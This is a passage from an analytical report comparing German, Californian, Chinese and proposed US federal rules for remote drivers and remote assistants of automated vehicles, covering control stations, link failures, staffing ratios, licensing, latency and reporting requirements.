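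The station must also play street sounds so that the driver can tell which direction they come from, and the driver may not switch them off. Its pedals and steering wheel must help the driver feel brake pressure and steering resistance. Zhao and colleagues' experiment supports providing steering resistance, though it had only five drivers. The ordinance does not require a moving seat, and Schippers and colleagues' test found no clear benefit from one.

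The speed limit of 80 km/h is well above the speeds covered by the evidence from real cars. Participants in both of those experiments drove at less than 20 km/h, and Vay's drivers in Las Vegas use streets with limits of up to 56 km/h. Remote driving at 80 km/h may be safe on a clear, straight road, but the available experiments do not show this.

GDV, the German insurers' association, criticised the draft ordinance for being too general about the operator's interface. It noted that most of the concrete requirements, such as the field of view, were ones that could be copied from in-car driving. It recommended naming ISO 9241, an international standard for the ergonomics of interactive systems, as a minimum, and warned that remote drivers could otherwise be blamed for a badly designed screen. The final requirements for the control station don't mention ISO 9241, and the warning seems justified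 because the remote driver is legally the driver.

### When the link fails

A remotely driven vehicle in Germany must detect on its own when it loses a connection it needs. It must then stop in as safe a place as possible, without endangering others, and turn on its hazard lights. The remote driver can resume only after someone has found and fixed the cause.

This requirement is demanding because a remotely driven car doesn't need a full ADS. The ordinance expressly allows simpler automation to carry out the stop. Such a car might pull over successfully on an empty road, but would struggle if the link failed while it was passing our double-parked van with the bus approaching. The ordinance also doesn't specify how soon the car must treat the link as failed, and at 80 km/h the car travels another 11 metres for each half second it waits.

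For driverless vehicles, the European, American and Japanese approaches rely on the automated driving system (ADS) to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, so the remote operator's difficulties begin only after the vehicle has stopped.

### Vehicles per person and hours of work

Germany limits remote drivers to one vehicle at a time. This limit needs little experimental support, because a person steering one car through traffic cannot watch another.

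China's exact ratio of one operator to three vehicles is harder to justify. Applied to Waymo's 3,000 cars, it would require 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70. Three vehicles may be a sensible limit for someone who has to watch continuously, but it could leave people who answer occasional requests with almost nothing to do. The right number also changes as the ADS improves. A limit on waiting time would adapt to this, but an inspector can check a fixed ratio by counting people.

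California took its 11-hour limit from the rules for truck drivers in their cabs, so the limit is not based on research into remote work. The California State Assembly notes that remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no such limit, although taxi drivers may not drive more than 12 hours without a six-hour break. The briefing also lists no limit for remote assistants. Aurora's 12-hour shifts would be unaffected because its specialists do not drive.

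These limits cover remote drivers, who are the least exposed to the vigilance decrement, and do nothing for people who monitor a fleet map.

Germany also requires the control station to check continuously that the remote driver is present and attentive. If the driver leaves, the vehicle must stop. If the driver seems inattentive, the station gives a warning first. The monitoring method has to meet the EU's requirements for drowsiness and attention warnings in ordinary cars. It may detect a driver who is falling asleep, but it cannot detect one who is watching the vehicle and misunderstands why it has stopped.

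### Licence, training and location

According to the same briefing, California requires both remote drivers and assistants to have a valid driver's licence. "Remote operators", which seems to be the briefing's term for remote drivers, must also have held a licence for three years, have no points for negligent driving and be licensed for the type of vehicle. The DMV confirmed to the committee that foreign licences count, so companies can run these operations from abroad.

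Half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas and need only a local driving licence. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that they have not proved that they know American traffic rules. This concern is reasonable for a question about a school bus, since many countries do not require oncoming traffic to stop for one. But a test on the relevant rules would address it more directly than a licence. A licence requirement would also exclude a few of Motional's operators, who could not get a licence because of a physical disability, though there is no obvious reason why they could not judge a street on a screen.

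The wrong answer in Austin came from an agent in Michigan, so employing agents in the United States does not prevent such errors. No published study seems to compare the error rates of agents with American and foreign licences.

Delay is a better argument for keeping remote drivers nearby. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel through fibre between California and the Philippines, so a round trip would use up about 110 of the 200 milliseconds Germany allows. But delay does not explain why Germany lets a driver in Munich steer a car in Berlin but not a driver in western Poland, which is closer. That rule presumably has more to do with whether German police and courts can reach the driver.

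Germany's ordinance requires remote drivers to be at least 21 and to learn about delay, motion sickness from screens, workload and situation awareness, among other topics. It sets no minimum number of training hours or kilometres. At Vay, safety drivers had to intervene much less often as trainees completed their first 400 km, which suggests that the amount of practice matters. The ordinance does require the vehicle's keeper to check each driver's performance regularly, on the road or in a simulator.

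In its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf einer Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften zur Erprobung* (2024), the freight industry association DSLV objected to making the vehicle's keeper responsible for training. It argued that hauliers, car rental firms and car-sharing companies could not set up their own training centres. The ministry kept the rule. Small companies have a fair complaint about cost, but training on the actual vehicle and station has clear benefits when delays and controls differ between systems.

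### California's 30 seconds

Since 1 July 2026, one California rule has required autonomous vehicle companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle. During the San Francisco power failure, one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, which shows why officials wanted a time limit.

The DMV's list of definitions does not include "situational awareness". An operator cannot know the surroundings of all 3,000 cars in advance, so the software would have to open the right car's video when a call arrives. Even then, 30 seconds may be too short to understand the scene, since operators in Scholtz and colleagues' field trials needed about that long when the vehicle reported a failed plan and far longer when it gave no cause. The 30-second limit for answering calls helps prevent long queues, but it only measures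 how quickly an operator picks up, not whether they understand the scene.

When companies apply to run driverless vehicles, they must describe what triggers a request for remote assistance, how long responses take and what data the remote assistant receives. They must also report "immobilizations", which are stops in a traffic lane that end only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, in person or remotely.

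This definition leaves out a car that waits 20 minutes for a remote assistant and then drives on by itself. In more than 96 per cent of Waymo's long stops on the day of the power failure, the car drove on by itself, so most of those stops would probably not appear in these reports. The new data will therefore include little about how often assistants help or how long cars wait for them.

### Voluntary standards

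The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group linked to SAE, published a best practice on remote assistance in 2023. It gives companies a shared description of the remote assistant's role and recommendations for carrying it out safely. It does not cover remote driving, and the law does not require companies to follow it.

BSI Flex 1887, guidance from Britain's national standards body, covers remote operation in tests and trials of early automated vehicles, according to Shi and colleagues. They also mention an informal document, discussed by a United Nations working party in 2024, that groups remote driving, monitoring and assistance as "remote management". Both documents help people use the same terms, but neither sets legal limits for commercial services.

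Germany's approval process includes two ISO standards. ISO 26262 covers dangerous faults in a vehicle's electronics. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, which could include a camera view that hides a child. Neither standard specifies how many seconds an operator needs to understand a junction.

### Senator Markey's proposals and the companies' case

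On 31 March 2026, Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistants. He also promised a bill with reporting requirements and standards for operators' location, delay and qualifications (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). So far, there is little public sign of either an industry-wide investigation or the bill. NHTSA had already questioned Waymo about remote assistance in its school-bus inquiry.

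His proposal for a limit on delay is the hardest to base on evidence, because his report found no research that identifies a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Setting an expiry time for each type of answer would make more sense than borrowing the figure of 0.2 or 0.3 seconds from remote driving. The case for mandatory reporting is stronger, because nobody can set sensible limits without knowing how often assistants answer, how long they take and how often they are wrong.

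A rule on where remote operators work could distinguish between tasks. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Waymo's team for handling collisions and contact with the police is already based in the United States.

The companies' main argument against strict rules is that the ADS drives and can reject an assistant's advice. Waymo adds that network quality matters more than distance. Industry comments also persuaded California to stop requiring a report on every ADS deactivation, because many were routine and revealed little about safety. The DMV accepted that no single standard fits every system, and asks each company for a "safety case", a structured argument that its vehicles are acceptably safe.

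This flexibility makes sense while the technology and the evidence are changing, because a fixed screen layout or staffing ratio could soon be out of date. But the company chooses the evidence, and California requires a description of how that evidence supports the argument, not all the evidence itself. The company could easily leave out an assistant's error rate.

In its ordinance on remote driving, Germany has tried to combine fixed limits with a way to revise them. Every keeper of a remotely driven vehicle must fund independent research on its effects on traffic and on the remote driver, and on whether the rules are suitable. This research will cover only remote driving, not the supervision of autonomous vehicles. Interim reports are due every year and a final report is due 36 months after registration, so results for the earliest vehicles should arrive before the ordinance expires.

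Smart Cities Dive describes a draft U.S. federal bill that would stop states and cities from regulating automated vehicles whose safety case is on file with NHTSA, with a possible exception for rules that already apply to vehicles in use. Similar bills failed in 2017, 2020 and 2021. If this one passed without federal standards for remote operators, it could remove California's rules without replacing them.
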